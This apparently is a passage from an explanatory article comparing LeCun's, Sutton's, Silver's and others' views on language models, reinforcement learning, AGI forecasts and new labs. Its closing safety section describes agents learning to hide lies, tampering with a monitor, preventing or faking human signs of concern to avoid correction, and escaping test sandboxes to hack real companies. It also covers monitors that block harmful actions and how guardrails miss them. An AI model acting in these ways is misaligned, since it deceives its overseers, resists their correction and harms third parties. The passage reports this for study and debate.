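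LeCun's recent claims are harder to test, partly because none has a deadline. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he said language models had succeeded "because language is easy" and would never reach humanlike intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he still considered them a dead end. In September he told a computer-vision conference that language and tokens alone would never get AI into the physical world, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. These claims are also mostly about text, while the leading commercial models also train on images and through RL, so even a humanlike successor might not refute the claims.

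In January 2025, TechCrunch reported Yann LeCun's prediction that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central component of an AI system. He gave the current approach perhaps three to five more years, which puts the forecast's due date between 2028 and 2030. It hasn't failed yet, but as of December 2026 the leading companies still build their agents around language models.

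### Solving a problem at first sight

LeCun asked in his April 2026 slides why AI systems can't solve a new problem "zero shot", meaning the first time they see it, by searching for a solution. Test results at the time supported his premise. ARC-AGI-3, a test released about a week earlier, puts an AI into small games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

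By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. These scores matter for LeCun's argument because the same slides define intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training.

He still has some replies. Players can try things out before succeeding, so the games test learning from a few trials more than success at first sight. Developers also had about eight months to prepare for this type of game, and a small game on a screen is much simpler than a kitchen seen through a camera. But reading his slide as a lasting limit on systems built from language models would have proved wrong within the year.

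### Is the language model a dead end?

Sutton thought language models were a dead end, according to the title of the interview with him that Patel published in September 2025. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against this if it means that language models would stop improving. It could also mean that systems that learn from experience will replace them, and it is too early to know whether that will happen.

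In April 2025, Silver and Sutton predicted that agents would soon improve mainly through their own interaction with the world. This has partly come true. RL has become a much larger part of training, and it lets models learn from their own attempts. But these models are first trained on human text, practise mostly on tasks set by people, and stop learning when they are released.

In July 2026, Sutton predicted that in roughly eight years learning from experience would be as widely accepted as language models are now (金, 2026, *对话强化学习之父萨顿*). He was disappointed by the previous eight years, in which he thought the industry had neglected the lesson of AlphaZero, but he saw the arrival of agents as a turning point. He even counted LeCun's company among the new firms devoted to learning from experience. That definition is so broad that the forecast could come true without showing that reward matters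 more than prediction.

### When will machines match people?

Sutton also told 金 that the industry's median estimate for the arrival of general intelligence was 2040, and that by those estimates it might come 10 years earlier or 20 years later. 胡 reports that Sutton said in his speech in Shanghai the same day that it might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. The table compares that range with other researchers' forecasts.

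| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What will arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee | In about a decade |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | In 5 to 20 years |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | Every human cognitive ability | In 5 to 10 years |
| Richard Sutton | July 2026 | General intelligence | In 5, 10 or even 20 years |
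| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Every human cognitive ability | In 2 to 3 years |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 (65 per cent likely) |

Karpathy and Sutskever gave their forecasts to Patel. Hassabis's October forecast comes from The Free Press Journal. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called his figure provisional. His "minimal" standard is lower than Hassabis's definition, which includes the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, so some of the gap between their dates comes from their different definitions.

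Researchers who expect AGI soon don't necessarily think current methods are enough. In January, Hassabis said at Davos that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. Kahn reports that the gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. LeCun and Sutton point to most of the same gaps. Hassabis seems to disagree with them mainly about how soon researchers will fill these gaps, and whether they can do it by extending current models.

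Among the more optimistic forecasters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two. The first forecast falls due in January 2027 and looks likely to fail. AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but Decrypt reported in October that about 88 per cent of the lab's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The second forecast falls due a year later, and AI is well on its way to meeting it in mathematics, at least.

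jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, notes that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, to begin in 2027. If 2027 passes without one, that will count against their forecast. It will say much less about Sutton's, whose upper limit of 20 years runs to 2046.

### Household robots

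LeCun often points out that we still don't have domestic robots or self-driving cars that can go anywhere. In his slides, he says that current robots don't come close to matching a ten-year-old who can clear the dinner table.

The gap is real but has narrowed. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed π0.5, one of the imitation-trained models from the third section, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it made mistakes. Later that year, the company reported that training a newer model with RL on its own attempts had more than doubled its speed at some of the hardest tasks. But in the RoboJEPA tests, π0.5 succeeded in picking up and placing an object only 53 per cent of the time, which is too unreliable for clearing a table.

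These models challenge LeCun's claim that this line of research can't handle the physical world, because their developers built them on networks that had already learned from images and text. No robot built on these models or on JEPA is reliable in ordinary homes yet. If one built on these models becomes reliable there, LeCun's claim will have been wrong, but he will have a strong case if JEPA robots get there first.

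AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that computer scientist Louis Castricato began to feel he was reaching a dead end after more than seven years of studying language models.

Sutton has a more practical explanation for slow progress. He told 金 that manufacturers design robots to carry out set instructions precisely, and that these robots break when they have to learn by trial and error. Openmind, his non-profit research institute, is working with a company in Beijing on a "robot kindergarten", where sturdier robots could explore for months instead of days. If RL on robots has failed partly because the robots wore out, its poor record so far is weaker evidence against the method than it appears.

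### Learning during use and from few trials

The sceptics' case is strongest on continual learning. Cursor can pool data from many users, but most learners have only their own stream of experience, as Khurram Javed points out in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton's proposed solution to forgetting has not yet been tested in a large model.

Developers may need a solution less urgently than he thinks. A model with fixed parameters learns the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game by keeping a record of what happened. That may be enough for a task lasting an hour, but it is much less clear that such a record can replace a lasting change in skill for an assistant that works with the same person for years.

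Progress on learning from few trials has been just as uneven. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that models can now do it in small digital worlds. In physical skills, they are still far behind LeCun's example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. His group came closest with V-JEPA 2, which needed little robot data but could do only simple tasks with one arm.

### Four companies

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, and he told the Davos audience that Meta's exclusive focus on language models was one reason. The company has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In his slides, LeCun says it aims to build systems that can learn from any source of data, plan at several levels, remember what has happened and accomplish new tasks without training. Some of its likely customers are in fields far removed from household robotics. A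 modern jet engine has more than 1,000 sensors, and LeCun wants a model that could learn from their readings how the engine responds to its controls.

Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 gave theoretical support to what JEPA learns to predict, but found current models brittle. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has disclosed little about its progress. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, uses it as the main example.

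David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, has made the largest bet on RL. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe. The company plans to reach superintelligence through RL. In September it added six people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, says the company will use Google's data centres to build what it calls "superlearners". So far, the public evidence for its approach is Silver's earlier work on games.

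Sutton's Oak Lab is much smaller. He left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's company, to found it with Javed in July 2026. Sutton says current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need a thorough reworking (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In November, Javed announced an investment co-led by Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners. They haven't disclosed the amount (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*).

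Oak Lab wants a machine with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that just storing that many parameters would take more than 20 watts with today's memory, but he thinks the goal is possible in five to ten years. Sutton argues that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about 100-fold in ten years, so a machine that needs 2,000 watts now would need 20 then. Over five years the same trend gives only a tenfold improvement, so meeting the early end of Javed's estimate would require algorithms that could already run such a machine on 200 watts.

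Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), doesn't fit neatly into either camp. He thinks language models generalise too weakly, doing very well on particular tasks but failing when the setting changes. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), he wants a learning mechanism closer to the brain's, with its own internal feedback. SSI keeps its research secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of that feedback resembles a value function.

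In July 2026, after looking at this research, the chipmaker Nvidia made what the two companies called a substantial investment in SSI. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, says SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year. 余 puts the investment at $5 billion, but IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) says the companies didn't disclose the terms, and lists earlier rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, which would make Nvidia's investment about $4 billion if there were no other rounds.

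SSI had planned to build superintelligence before releasing any product, but by late August it was reportedly close to launching one. גלעד (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, says the product is meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. If it works, it would be an important test of Sutton's claim that continual learning needs a fundamentally new approach.

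Funding is weak evidence about which view is right, and some investors have backed more than one. Flying Fish Ventures invested in both Oak Lab and Ineffable, and Sequoia in both Oak Lab and SSI.

### What the choice means for safety

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks learning from experience is especially dangerous. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he replied to Silver and Sutton's essay. An agent that loses reward whenever somebody catches it lying could learn either to be honest or to avoid getting caught, and its rewards would be the same either way. The health assistant in Silver and Sutton's example could likewise get more reward by tampering with the heart-rate monitor than by improving anyone's health. A more capable agent will find more such options.

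Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward as they go along. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward before it did serious harm. This works as long as the agent can't prevent or fake the signs of concern, but an agent that expects a correction to reduce its reward has a reason to do both. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, makes a more basic objection to arguments like Byrnes's, which is that rewards shape an agent's habits during training but need not make it want reward itself. Experiments would then have to show how a particular agent turns out. Continual learning would make those experiments less useful, because an agent that passed its tests in March could have learned something quite different by June.

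Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, would avoid building agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities, but has no goals of its own. It could also supervise agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was above a set limit.

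The main objection to Bengio's plan is that a company can easily turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Companies have a strong commercial reason to do this, because agents are more useful than advisers. The plan also depends on whether a machine can learn most of what matters by prediction, the question that divides LeCun and Sutton. If it can, a safe predictor could also be very knowledgeable. If it has to act to learn, a predictor without goals may know too little to judge what a more experienced agent is about to do.

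LeCun thinks designers can make agents controllable by giving them the right cost functions. His planner would search only for actions that accomplish its task within its guardrails. In his 2022 paper, he wrote that learning must not be able to change the built-in part of the cost function, and suggested that this part might make the agent find human pain unpleasant. Byrnes objected in a 2023 post that nobody knows how to write such a drive as a program.

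Search makes any guardrail mistake more serious. Suppose a planner compares 9,000 action sequences, as LeWorldModel can, and 900 of them are harmful. If the guardrail misses one harmful sequence in 1,000 and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful sequence gets through is $1 - 0.999^{900}$, or 59 per cent. The planner will choose that sequence if it also scores best on the task, as harmful shortcuts often do.

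LeCun is not worried by incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of tests and hacked real companies. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called them "totally preventable" and said the agents had done exactly what people asked, inside badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Anthropic's account of four similar incidents with its own models partly supports him, because a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. But Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and a better sandbox would have contained the models without correcting that judgement.
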